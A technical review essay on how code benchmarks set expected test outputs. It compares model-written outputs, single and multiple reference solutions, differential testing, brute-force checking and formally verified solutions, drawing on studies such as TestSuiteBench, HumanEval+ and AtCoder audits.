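In October, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (*TestSuiteBench*, 2026) gave coding agents written specifications of 165 open-source command-line programs and asked for a complete test suite for each. The agents did not see the original programs. A test counted as valid if the original program passed it. To measure the suites' strength, the researchers made an average of 74 mutants per program, each breaking one requirement, and counted how many failed at least one valid test.

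They also searched the agents' logs for attempts to build a working version of the program while writing tests, and reported results for four of the six agents.

| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Runs with an attempt to build the program, of 165 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 102 |
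| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | – |

On average, 88% of the tests were valid, much higher than the figures from 2024 and 2025. But the validity column does not measure how well a model computes outputs in text, because most of the Opus runs included an attempt to build the program, which the agent could have used to check its answers. Sol almost never tried to build the program and still reached 94.4%, so doing so was not essential.

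The specifications were also unusually clear. The researchers had agents revise them until fewer than 5% of the failing tests were blamed on the wording. For 30 of the programs, the researchers gave Sol the developers' own documentation instead, and the share of its tests that were valid fell from 86.7% to 75.4%.

A test can be valid because it checks very little. One program can produce a setup script for the Elvish command shell, and one of its mutants produced a script for a different shell instead. Opus wrote a test that requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so both the reference implementation and the mutant passed. An exact expected output would have caught the mutant, but exact outputs are also easier to get wrong.

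When Egashira and colleagues let Sol run the reference implementation, the share of its tests that were invalid fell from 5.6% to 1.6%, but the share of mutants they killed rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. Running the reference corrected most of the wrong outputs but did not lead Sol to choose better inputs. For example, one program's search command must accept several files, and a mutant ignored every file but the first. Sol's tests missed this mutant because they gave the command only one file.

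Even 96.1% is low for a benchmark that requires a program to pass every test. In a suite of 600 tests, a typical size for these programs, about 23 would be invalid, and the reference implementation would fail.

### How errors add up across a suite

Wrong outputs add up across a suite in the same way as illegal inputs. If a model gets each output right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* outputs are right is

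$$p^n$$

If a model states each expected output correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a suite of 20 tests has a 36% chance of containing no wrong outputs. The table gives the chance for other accuracies and suite sizes. HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per problem.

| Accuracy per test | 3 tests | 20 tests | 100 tests | 764 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 1.2% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
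| 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% | 0.05% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% | 47% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.8% | 99% | 93% |

If a model states the expected output correctly 99% of the time, a suite of 764 tests would have no wrong outputs about once in 2,200 attempts. To have an even chance of producing such a suite, the model could make only about one mistake in 1,100 outputs.

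Real mistakes are not independent. A model that misreads a problem statement may get many of the expected outputs for that problem wrong, and it may get all of them right on an easy problem. Two of the studies report both the accuracy per test and the share of problems on which every output was right, so the formula can be checked against their results.

| Model and benchmark | Outputs per problem | Accuracy per test | All right if independent | All right in fact |
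|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, HumanEval | 20 | 79.9% | 1.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MBPP | 20 | 78.1% | 0.7% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.2, CRUXEval | 10 | 79.6% | 10% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano, CRUXEval | 10 | 96.6% | 71% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, CRUXEval | 10 | 99.4% | 94% | 97.2% |

In every row, the formula underestimates how many problems have no wrong outputs, because mistakes cluster in some problems. The gap is wide for the less accurate models. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini wrote at least one wrong output for 119 of HumanEval's 164 problems. If a benchmark used those outputs, a model that solved every problem correctly would score about 27%.

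Clustering makes less difference when accuracy is high. Gemini 3 Pro got every output right for 97.2% of the CRUXEval functions, but about one function in 36 still had a wrong answer among only ten tests. The functions were also short, and the model could see their code.

### Discussion among several agents

One way to catch mistakes is to have several model agents review the outputs before anyone uses them. In CANDOR, a system from 2025 that *Nexus* used for comparison, agents with similar instructions discuss the outputs until they settle on an answer. Nexus gives its agents different roles:

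1. One agent quickly drafts an output for each of the 20 inputs, and another lists the requirements in the problem statement.
2. Four reviewers correct the drafts. One checks them against the statement, one looks at boundary cases, one considers what the function is for, and one works through an algorithm step by step.
3. A final agent reads the reviews, resolves disagreements and writes the 20 outputs.

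All the agents run on the same model. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of discussion added or removed, compared with asking the model once. The Nexus column covers only the discussion, not that system's later steps.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-mini with CANDOR | GPT-4.1-mini with Nexus discussion | Qwen-32B with CANDOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +11.4 | −26.9 |
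| HumanEval Pro | +12.2 | +14.6 | −7.8 |
| MBPP | +5.7 | +7.0 | −36.0 |
| MBPP Pro | +9.8 | +10.4 | −24.0 |
| TestEval | +11.1 | +3.9 | +6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | +0.8 | −0.2 | +25.8 |
| ULT | +1.3 | +2.2 | +1.9 |

With GPT-4.1-mini, discussion among agents helped most on short functions. With CANDOR, the share of HumanEval problems with no wrong expected outputs rose from 27.4% to 56.1%. Some of this gain may come from using more computation on each answer, since neither method was compared with a single agent that reasons for as long.

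Huang, Du and colleagues attribute the quality of Nexus's discussion to the reviewers' different roles, and removing any one reviewer lowered the full system's accuracy. But discussion produced similar average gains in the two systems, 7.6 points for CANDOR and 7.0 for Nexus. Nexus's four reviewers share the same underlying model despite their different roles, so an error in how it interprets the problem statement may appear in all four reviews.

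With Qwen-32B, CANDOR made the outputs much worse on four of the seven benchmarks. On MBPP, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 17.0%. The study does not establish why. Malformed replies may be part of the reason, because Luo and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1, the model that Qwen-32B learned from, often wrote a solution when asked for tests. In a discussion, each reply goes to other agents, so a malformed one can cause errors at more points.

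Discussion barely improved GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on LiveCodeBench, where the problems come from contests and the computations are longer. More than half of its expected outputs were still wrong afterwards. Accuracy rose from about 46% to 57% only when Nexus also ran a program that a model had written for the purpose.

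## Taking the expected output from a reference solution

A language model can write a test input that exposes a bug and still give the wrong expected output for it. Benchmark builders often keep only the input, then run a reference solution to get the output. This works only if the reference solution is correct on that input, and about one in ten of HumanEval's reference solutions had a defect. The method is still attractive because a mistake in one short program is much easier to fix than mistakes spread over thousands of stored outputs.

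### The procedure

Once a model has proposed an input, the builder does the rest:

1. Check that the input is allowed.
2. Run the reference solution on it.
3. Store the result as the expected output.
4. Discard any output that the model wrote.

In the LeetCode problem about the longest stretch without a repeated letter, a model might propose the input "dvdf" with the answer 2. The reference solution returns 3, so the benchmark builder stores 3. The model's wrong answer does no harm, and its input still exposes programs that take a shortcut and return 2.

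A reference solution can also set the time limit. In HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues allow a program four times the reference solution's running time on the same test, and at least 0.2 seconds. Outputs normally have to match exactly, but decimal numbers may differ by up to a millionth unless HumanEval specifies another tolerance.

HumanEval uses reference solutions written by its builders. For *EffiBench*, Huang and colleagues took the solutions with the most stars on LeetCode's discussion forum and edited some of them to run outside the site. *PROBE* (2026) uses reference solutions for a different purpose, judging code quality, and takes them from CodeNet, a collection of programs that includes many incorrect ones. Its builders dropped the programs labelled incorrect, then those that failed CodeNet's tests, and finally those that failed the builders' own, fuller test suites.

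### Four premises

The argument for storing the reference solution's output has four premises:

1. The input is allowed.
2. The reference solution is correct on that input.
3. The run is repeatable, so the same input always gives the same output.
4. Only one output is right.

If all four are true, every correct program returns the stored output, and any program that returns something else is wrong.

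The second premise doesn't require the reference solution to be perfect. One that fails only on empty lists still gives the right expected output for every other list. But builders ask models for boundary cases, where a reference solution is most likely to be wrong.

| False premise | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| The input is allowed | A graph with a forbidden cycle | The stored output is arbitrary, and correct programs may fail |
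| The reference is correct | A date checker that rejects 31 December | Correct programs fail, and programs with the same mistake pass |
| The run is repeatable | A program that lists a set of words in an order that changes between runs | Even the reference solution may fail its own test |
| Only one output is right | A graph whose nodes have several valid orders | Correct programs fail if they choose a different order |

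Validators reject most illegal inputs, and problems with several correct outputs need a checker. To test repeatability, a builder can run the reference solution several times and drop any test whose output changes. This does not reveal outputs that would differ on a computer with different software. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of scientific programming problems, reports five subproblems whose stored answers changed only because the same code gave different values in a newer software environment.

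Something similar may affect two problems in the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded HumanEval 32 and MBPP 590 because their reference solutions failed their own test suites in the study's testing software. If those same solutions produced the expected outputs, the failures must come from a difference in the software or in how it compared outputs, rather than from faulty logic in the solutions.

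### Eighteen defects in HumanEval's reference solutions

Rerunning a reference solution cannot show whether it is correct, because its outputs will match the stored ones even when they are wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote a second implementation for every HumanEval problem and ran both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differed, one of the programs was probably wrong. They found 18 defects in the original solutions, equal to 11% of the 164 problems.

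| Defect | Number | Effect on tests made with the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong logic | 10 | Wrong expected outputs for some inputs |
| Missed edge case, such as an empty list | 5 | A wrong expected output or a crash on that case |
| Too slow | 3 | Correct outputs, but overly generous time limits |

One of the ten logic errors is in problem 124, which asks whether a date is valid. With the variables renamed and each list of months given a name, the faulty lines of the reference solution are:

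```python
if m in months_of_31 and d < 1 or d > 31:
    return False
if m in months_of_30 and d < 1 or d > 30:
    return False
```

The second condition should apply only to April, June, September and November. But in Python "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the condition means this:

```python
(m in months_of_30 and d < 1) or d > 30
```

The limit of 30 days therefore applies to every month. The table traces both conditions for 31 December 1999.

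| Part of the condition | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| The month is in the list | True | False |
| The day is below 1 | False | False |
| Both of these | False | False |
| The day is above the limit | False (31 > 31) | True (31 > 30) |
| Whole condition | False | True |

The first condition lets the date through, and the second makes the function return False. The same happens on the 31st of any other month, so these lines reject seven valid dates a year. Parentheses around "d < 1 or d > 30" correct the second condition, and the first needs the same change.

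None of HumanEval's original tests exposed the mistake, but EvalPlus did when it generated the input "12-31-1999". If Liu and colleagues had trusted the old reference solution, they would have stored False as the expected output for this input, and every correct program would have failed the test. An input that can expose a mistake in a model's program can also trigger one in the reference solution.

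Suppose HumanEval+ had taken its expected outputs from the old solutions and included at least one input that exposed each of the 15 defects in logic or edge cases. A model that solved every problem correctly would then have passed only 149 of 164, or 90.9%.

A later audit confirmed that such defects are common. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) ran reference solutions against stronger tests, and 17 of HumanEval's 164 failed, as did 8 of the 91 it checked from MBPP. The stronger tests themselves had the wrong expected output in three cases and missed a defect in the reference solution for HumanEval 141. A re-examination then found two more faulty programs among those audited.

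Other benchmarks have similar problems. The audit for *CodeAssay* found seven reference solutions that failed or contradicted their own tests, and five with security flaws. *How Should I Build A Benchmark?* (2025) surveyed 274 code benchmarks and reported that nearly 70% were built without any steps to assure the quality of their data. It also found incorrect reference code in some highly cited benchmarks.

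### Concentrated and scattered errors

Even with these errors, reference solutions are more reliable than older models. GPT-4.1-mini got at least one output wrong on most HumanEval problems, whereas at most 15 of the original reference solutions could give a wrong output. But Gemini 3 Pro made very few mistakes on the short CRUXEval functions, so the best models may now be more accurate on easy problems than a carelessly checked set of reference solutions.

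The stronger argument is that errors are easier to find and repair in a reference solution than in a model's expected outputs. HumanEval+ has about 125,000 test cases. According to Huang and colleagues, HumanEval's reference solutions average 6.3 lines, so a programmer could read all 164 of them, about 1,000 lines, in a day or two. If a model had instead written the expected outputs and got 99% of them right, about 1,250 would be wrong, with nothing to mark which ones.

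Fixing a bug in a reference solution can also correct many expected outputs at once. Once someone has added the parentheses to the date checker, rerunning it corrects the expected output for every 31st in the suite. If a model had written those outputs, correcting one would leave the rest as they were. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) compared 541 model-written tests for CodeContests problems with reference solutions, and the stated output matched in 70.8%. Anyone repairing the other 158 or so by hand would have to work through each one. A model's errors do tend to cluster in certain problems, but no single code change would correct a whole cluster.

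Most errors can share a single cause even when a model writes the reference solutions. *X-Coder* (2026) generated programming tasks, solutions and tests for training, and people then checked 150 of the tasks. The chosen solution was wrong for 12.7% of them, and the same share had wrong expected outputs. These outputs came from a vote among programs, so this is not a pure case of using a single reference solution. Still, 94% of the wrong outputs had the same cause. Some tasks asked for a function without specifying how to read input and print output, so their tests ended up with empty expected outputs. One automatic filter removed them.

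Repair is sometimes harder. In *SciCode-Verified*, correcting one problem forced the researchers to redesign the tests for six later subproblems. *VeriEquivBench* (2025) reports faults in 14 of 50 expert-written programs with formal specifications, which are precise descriptions of correct behavior written in a logical language. The fault was sometimes in the specification and sometimes in the code, and the researchers managed to repair only eight of the 14.

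But a concentrated error is also systematic. The faulty date checker gives the same wrong answer for 31 December every time, so repeated runs cannot reveal the mistake. Generating more inputs only makes the suite more likely to include such a date with the wrong expected output. Programs with the same mistake pass, so a model that had memorized HumanEval's faulty solution would score higher than one that wrote a correct one.

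Builders may also blame the models for these failures. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents repair old software or rebuild programs from specifications. The researchers found 28 defects in its grading programs, 24 of which rejected correct work. In all but one case, they had at first blamed the model for the discrepancy. Not all of these defects were in reference solutions, but a faulty reference solution also makes a capable model fail repeatedly. When several good models fail the same test, the builder should check the expected output before concluding that the problem is hard.

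### Where an oracle's authority comes from

When Liu and colleagues' two date checkers disagreed, the problem statement and the calendar showed which was right. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, call such a reference the oracle's source of authority, meaning whatever one would cite to defend a pass or a fail. Their review covers 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle, acts as one or helps to determine one. The table applies the seven sources they distinguish to the date problem and gives the number of studies that rely mainly on each.

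| Source of authority | Possible defense of a verdict on 31 December | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The problem statement gives December 31 days | 35 |
| Current implementation | The code under test, or its existing tests, already treat the date this way | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | The model judges that the date is valid | 17 |
| A person | A reviewer applies a criterion of their own | 7 |
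| Comparison with another implementation | A separate program accepts the date | 5 |
| An earlier version | The previous release accepted the date | 2 |
| Signs of failure in any program | The program crashed or returned malformed output | 0 |

A reference solution belongs in the fifth row, which contains only five studies. The low number doesn't mean that benchmark builders rarely use reference solutions, because Mughal and Bilal excluded studies that follow the procedure described here, in which the model generates only the inputs.

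The authority for an expected output is separate from how the test runs. A test that expects True for "12-31-1999" looks the same whether that value came from the problem statement, a reference solution or a model's guess. The source matters when someone disputes the value. A benchmark builder can reread the statement or inspect the reference solution, but if the value was a model's guess, there is nothing outside the model to check. If a model wrote the value after reading the problem statement, the statement is the authority, although the model may have misread it.

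Expected outputs taken from the current implementation repeat any mistakes it makes. If a tool reads the faulty date checker and writes tests that record its behavior, the tests will detect later changes but not the existing mistake. A separate implementation can expose the mistake if it doesn't contain the same one. Mughal and Bilal regard an independently developed reference as stronger evidence than agreement among programs that one model wrote.

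They present this ordering as a conceptual claim rather than a measurement of error rates, and note that a faulty specification can be less reliable than a well-tested reference solution. Recent audits support this. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) used AI agents to examine formal specifications in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and found 81 entries with flawed reference specifications.

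Proofs do not remove the problem, because they can only show that a program or a check agrees with the specification as written. *AuXSpec* (2026), a paper on turning problem statements into formal specifications, reports 14 specification errors in a test set of 300 problems. Nine were found only by human reviewers, and in all nine cases a proof had already succeeded against the wrong specification. Attempts to write proofs exposed two errors that the reviewers had missed, and both methods found the other three.

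### ProgramBench, where the program defines correct behavior

Benchmark builders can avoid the question of whether a reference program is correct by defining its behavior as correct. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) does this for 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, and treats each original program as "the complete specification". An agent gets the finished program and its documentation, but not the source code or internet access, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

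To make the tests, another agent explores the original program with access to its source code, tries various inputs and writes down what should happen. The builders then run every test on the original several times and discard any that it does not pass consistently. They also discard tests that a dummy program can pass. The median task has 770 tests.

This makes two of the four premises true by definition. The second holds because whatever the original does is correct, and the fourth because the original's output is the required one, even when it is an error message for a bad input. Only repeatability still needs testing, which is the purpose of the repeated runs.

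The drawback is that the benchmark measures how closely the agent imitates the original program, including its bugs. If HumanEval's faulty date checker were one of the programs, a rebuilt version that correctly accepted 31 December would fail. Yang and colleagues accept this because the agent can run the original and see what it does. They also argue that people cannot consistently separate meaningful behavior from accidents of implementation. For example, whether the eighth decimal place matters depends on what the program is for.

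Critics have objected to the choice of inputs instead. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a blog post, reports that the tests for seqtk, a tool for biological sequence data, use two subcommands that the supplied documentation does not mention. The expected outputs are right by definition, but an agent has little reason to try commands it does not know exist. The post contradicts Yang and colleagues' own audit, which found no tests of undocumented commands. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a 50-task revision of the benchmark by the company Vetto, likewise describes the documentation as only part of the specification and leaves the agent to discover the rest by running the program.

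A single unfair test matters because an agent has to pass every test to solve a task. In May 2026, none of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested fully rebuilt any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

When the benchmark scores a model, it ignores tests labeled as failed by the original program. In these tests, either the test-writing agent expected the wrong behavior or the program behaved inconsistently, and running the original program revealed the problem. A commenter on the blog post had raised the further worry that one task contained 79 tests with this label, about 10% of the total.

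## Checking one reference solution against several

A builder who runs only one reference solution cannot tell when its output is wrong. Comparing several independently written solutions reveals many wrong outputs. It also exposes illegal inputs, because correct programs often treat them differently. But the solutions can all agree on a wrong output, so careful researchers also check that each input is legal and settle disagreements between solutions with a slow program that tries every possibility.

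### Differential testing

*Differential testing* means running two or more implementations of the same task on the same input and comparing their outputs. If the input is legal and has only one right output, any difference means that at least one program is wrong. Contest sites make this easy because many people solve the same problem. The 106 AtCoder problems that Xie and colleagues audited average over 2,000 accepted C++ solutions each.

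In one of those problems, a program receives a whole number *N* and counts the values of *K*, from 2 to *N*, that reduce *N* to 1. Each step divides *N* by *K* if the division is exact and otherwise subtracts *K*, and the steps repeat until *N* is less than *K*. For *N* = 3, both 2 and 3 work, so the answer is 2. Xie and colleagues found an accepted program that outputs 3, because it also counts *K* = 1.

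The table shows what a builder would store if some of three reference solutions made this mistake.

| Outputs for *N* = 3 | If all three must agree | If the majority decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 3 | Test dropped | 2 |
| 2, 3, 3 | Test dropped | 3 (wrong) |
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 (wrong) | 3 (wrong) |

Requiring full agreement is safer, but it costs the builder a good test whenever one reference solution is faulty.

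HardTests (He et al.) used a looser rule. It took up to eight human-written solutions per problem, starting with the most reliable sources, and ran each on every input. If two solutions gave equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agreed on became the expected outputs. Requiring 100% agreement would discard a whole problem because of one illegal input that the validator had missed. But because only two solutions have to agree, two with the same mistake can satisfy the rule even if all the others disagree with them.

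He et al. rated accepted AtCoder programs as highly reliable, programs from online tutorials as moderately reliable, and TACO solutions that fail TACO's own tests as least reliable. They still kept the TACO solutions as candidates because some of TACO's tests are wrong.

Of the 32,500 problems attempted, 6.62% were lost because every available solution was faulty, and another 5.85% because the agreement rule left no outputs. A builder using a single solution per problem would probably have kept many of the second group without noticing anything wrong.

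### How one reference inflated a result

In August 2026, Liang and colleagues measured how far a single reference solution can mislead researchers who compare ways of generating tests. A small model wrote up to three inputs per task. In the "evolved" version, an ordinary program also made six altered copies, for up to nine candidates. The researchers wanted to know whether the altered inputs helped to catch wrong programs. They proceeded as follows:

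1. One accepted solution, fixed in advance, runs every candidate input and supplies the expected output.
2. The researchers split the task's wrong programs into two halves. An algorithm picks up to three tests that together catch as many programs as possible in one half.
3. The score is the share of the other half that those tests catch. The halves then swap roles.
4. The researchers freeze the chosen tests and run the remaining accepted solutions on them. If any solution fails or gives a different output, they delete the test and do not replace it.
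5. They score the surviving tests again.

Both scores start from the same chosen tests, so any difference between them comes from the audit. If the algorithm had been able to replace deleted tests, the second score would also have reflected a new search.

The table shows the evolved version's gain over the original inputs, in percentage points, by the number of accepted solutions that had to agree. The development tasks had between three and ten accepted solutions, and the Codeforces tasks had three.

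| Tasks and model | One solution | Two | Three | All | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 142 development tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 10.58 | 4.32 | 2.38 | −0.02 | 10.60 |
| 142 development tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 13.38 | 3.66 | 1.11 | −1.47 | 14.85 |
| 114 Codeforces tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 11.58 | 3.60 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 9.46 |
| 114 Codeforces tasks, Qwen3.5-9B | 12.57 | 3.99 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 10.39 |

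With one reference solution, evolving the tests seemed to add more than ten points. After the full audit, the gain was about two points on the Codeforces tasks and zero on the others. Using a single reference had inflated the gain by 9.46 to 14.85 points. Adding a second solution removed 59% to 84% of that inflation.

Most of the false gain came from altered inputs that broke one of the problem's input rules. For example, if the reference solution prints "1" for a graph with a forbidden cycle, a wrong program that prints anything else appears to have been caught. The selection step makes this worse because it favors inputs on which many wrong programs differ from the reference.

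Using a single reference also obscured the difference between two methods. Liang and colleagues compared evolving the tests, which alters the model's first answer, with asking the model three times. Both methods give up to nine candidates. For the 9B model, evolving the tests scored slightly higher with one reference, but the lead was within the margin of error. With two references, it scored 4 to 6 points lower. After the full audit, asking three times was better for both models and both sets of tasks, by 6.01 to 18.83 points.

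### What reviewers made of the disputed inputs

When accepted solutions disagree on an input, the input may be illegal or one of the solutions may be wrong. To find out which, Liang and colleagues gave a sample of 300 of the 1,110 disputed inputs to two doctoral students in software engineering. Each student saw only the problem statement, its examples and the input, and independently judged whether the input was valid. If it was, the student also worked out the right output.

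Both reviewers called 275 of the 300 sampled inputs invalid and 18 valid, and they disagreed on the other seven. Some kinds of input were more common in the sample than in the full set. After correcting for this, the researchers estimated that both reviewers would call 94.41% of all disputed inputs invalid and 3.60% valid.

Dropping disputed tests is therefore usually right, but it also removes some good ones. In 13 of the 18 valid cases, the reviewers' answer supported the original reference solution, so the audit had deleted a correct test. In one case it supported another accepted solution, so the original expected output was wrong. The remaining four were unclear. Some disputes were only about speed, and three disappeared when the researchers relaxed the limits on running the programs.

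The share of disputed inputs that were valid also depended on their source. It was 2.42% for the evolved tests and 27.91% for those from asking the model again. The second figure is based on only 50 inputs, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. Still, it suggests that a disputed input written directly by a model deserves a closer look, because it may be a legal case that some accepted programs get wrong.

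### Earlier audits of AtCoder

The same technique can test the contest sites themselves. Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems and found 3,440 wrong ones (about 0.6%), spread over 43.4% of the problems. The official tests had run every line of code in 88.2% of these wrong programs, which is further evidence that tests with full line coverage can miss mistakes.

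The researchers used random tests to decide which programs were wrong in *TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024), a dataset based on the same work. They wrote a random input generator by hand for each problem and made 100 inputs with it. They left out 48 problems that allow several correct outputs. For the rest, they ran all the accepted programs on each input and treated the most common output as correct.

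They called the share of programs that gave this output its dominance ratio. If 99 programs print "yes" and one prints "no", the ratio is 0.99 and "yes" is very probably right. The researchers checked every test with a ratio below 0.95 by hand. In each of the three programming languages, at least 80% of the tests that exposed a mistake were above that level. The final dataset has 3,043 wrong programs from 324 problems.

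### From 746 flags to 589 wrong programs

The audit by Xie and colleagues used inputs from coding agents instead of random ones and checked each result in more ways. It covered 20,375 accepted C++ submissions to 106 AtCoder problems, with at most 200 per problem. As in the Codeforces experiment, each agent worked from the problem statement and one accepted solution. It did not see the submissions under audit or the official tests. The expected output for each input was the majority output of eight accepted solutions, including the one the agent had seen.

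The table follows the results for one agent, OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.4.

| Step | Submissions removed | Submissions left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the accepted submissions | – | 20,375 |
| Keep those that give a wrong answer or crash only on the agent's tests | 19,629 | 746 |
| Remove those that the official tests reject as too slow when rerun | 10 | 736 |
| Remove those whose failure does not repeat | 7 | 729 |
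| Remove those that a larger vote of accepted programs supports | 125 | 604 |
| Remove those that differ only by a small rounding error | 15 | 589 |

The 589 remaining submissions are 2.9% of those audited. They come from 74 problems, and hardly any are near-copies of one another. The 2.9% share is higher than in the 2023 audit, but that audit covered a much wider range of problems, so better inputs may not explain the whole difference.

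Of the 589 submissions, 545 gave a wrong answer and 44 crashed. One crash occurred on a problem about coloring a row of blocks with a limit on how many neighboring pairs may match. For three blocks, two colors and up to two matching pairs, every coloring is allowed, so the answer is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The submission reserved too little memory for its table when all pairs may match, so it wrote past the end of the table and crashed.

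Each failing input also had to pass a validator that a model had written from the problem statement alone. To check that the validators weren't too lenient, Xie and colleagues had a model from a different family write 62 inputs, such as a tree with a cycle, that were correctly formatted but broke a rule of the problem. The validators rejected all 62, as well as 354 inputs with damaged formatting.

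The legality check removed none of Codex's 589 findings, but it made a large difference to the results from the other four agents. Together, the five agents found 906 wrong submissions. Xie and colleagues dropped another 1,094 submissions that had failed only on illegal inputs. Including them would have more than doubled the total. Majority voting gives little protection against illegal inputs, because five of eight programs can easily handle one the same way. One of the researchers reviewed 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none.

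The agents' tests complement the official ones but do not replace them. On programs that AtCoder had rejected, the official tests caught slightly more mistakes than any agent's tests, and Codex's tests missed 1,136 wrong programs that the official ones caught. The official tests' score is also lower than it might be, because the comparison ignores whether a program is too slow, and slow programs account for about nine in ten of the official tests' apparent misses.

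### When the eight references were the outlier

The 125 withdrawn flags show that an output shared by all eight reference solutions can mislead an audit. For each flag, Xie and colleagues ran a sample of 80 accepted submissions to the same problem. If most of them produced the same output as the flagged program, the researchers withdrew the flag.

A single problem accounted for 123 of the 125 flags. The researchers checked those flags against all 200 accepted submissions in their sample for that problem, and the results supported the flagged programs every time. If they had trusted the eight references, they would have reported more than 120 apparently correct programs as wrong.

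Eight solutions can be unrepresentative by chance. If 77 of 200 accepted programs give one output and the other 123 give another, eight programs drawn at random have about a 15% chance of including five or more from the smaller group. A builder can spot this because most of the accepted programs fail the new test.

Xie and colleagues also calculated the effect of using fewer reference solutions. They would have kept 92.5% of their 589 findings with one reference and all of them with three. Some findings are lost with a single reference because it can give the same wrong output as the program under audit.

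Three references are not always enough, and even eight were too few for the problem with 123 withdrawn flags. The calculation does not capture this because it includes only the 589 findings that survived every check. It counts the real mistakes that a smaller group would miss, but not the correct programs that the group would wrongly flag.

### Why agreement is not proof

A reference solution from a contest site counts as correct because it passed the site's tests. If those tests miss a case, a solution that gets it wrong can still pass. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses 1,046 submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a programming site, that passed the standard tests before other users found inputs on which they failed. Until then, any of these submissions could have served as a reference solution.

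More solutions help only if their mistakes are at least partly independent. Suppose accepted programs are wrong 3% of the time, averaged over all inputs. The table compares two extreme cases.

| How the mistakes are spread | Chance that three references are all wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently across programs and inputs | 0.0027% |
| Every program is wrong on the same 3% of inputs | 3% |

If all the reference solutions made the same mistakes, a hundred would be no better than one. Real mistakes fall somewhere between identical and independent, and they overlap more on the tricky inputs that benchmark builders want.

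Programs by separate authors can share a mistake when their authors misread the problem statement in the same way. As an extra check on their findings, Xie and colleagues had a model write a new solution to each problem without seeing the expected outputs. For one problem, the model misread the statement in the same way as the faulty submissions' authors, so its solution agreed with theirs. An exhaustive search then showed that all of these solutions were wrong.

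The most common answer can also be wrong. In a separate check on recent Codeforces problems, the most common output among model-written solutions differed from the human references' answer on 15 inputs. Xie and colleagues concluded that the references were right in all 15 cases.

### Slow programs that try everything

A *brute-force* program solves a problem by following the statement literally and trying every possibility. It is too slow for a contest but much simpler than a fast solution, so it has fewer places for a mistake to hide. For the problem about reducing *N* to 1, it needs only a few lines:

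```python
def count(n):
    good = 0
    for k in range(2, n + 1):
        m = n
        while m >= k:
            if m % k == 0:
                m = m // k
            else:
                m = m - k
        if m == 1:
            good += 1
    return good
```

Fast solutions avoid this search by working with the divisors of *N* and *N* − 1. Because 1 divides every number, several programmers might easily count it by accident. The brute-force program starts at 2, as specified in the problem statement, so it avoids this mistake. If three fast solutions all gave 3 as the answer for *N* = 3, the brute-force program's answer would differ from theirs.

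Problem-setters check their own solutions the same way. A commenter on mazihang2022's Codeforces blog recommends brute-force solutions partly because they help detect an incorrect solution by the problem's author.

The main limitation of brute force is input size. *N* can be as large as a trillion in this problem, and no computer could try every value of *K* in a reasonable time. Xie and colleagues confirmed 13 of the 15 disputed Codeforces outputs by brute force, but the inputs for the other two were too large. Mistakes that appear only with large numbers are therefore hard to check this way. One example is integer overflow, where a result is too big for the space the program reserved for it. A model that sorted the 589 AtCoder findings by type put 62 in this category, although its labels were rough.

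A brute-force program also depends on how its author reads the problem statement, so it is most useful when that author has not seen the fast solutions.

### Formally verified solutions

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,006 LeetCode and Codeforces problems whose reference solutions come with proofs. The solutions are in Rust, and a tool called Verus checks the proofs. Each problem has a formal specification with preconditions for the input and *postconditions*, which state what the output must be for a given input. The proof shows that the reference solution meets the postconditions for every legal input, large or small.

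The builders ran these solutions to produce the expected outputs for an average of 246 tests per problem. They also had a model write generator programs, along with proofs that every input the generators produce satisfies the preconditions. These proofs cover all the inputs in advance, unlike an ordinary validator, which checks them one at a time.

The proofs show only that programs meet their specifications, and 132 of the 1,006 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. In one LeetCode problem, a program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The original postconditions allowed other negative positions, so a faulty program that returned [−9, −8] could still have had a valid proof.

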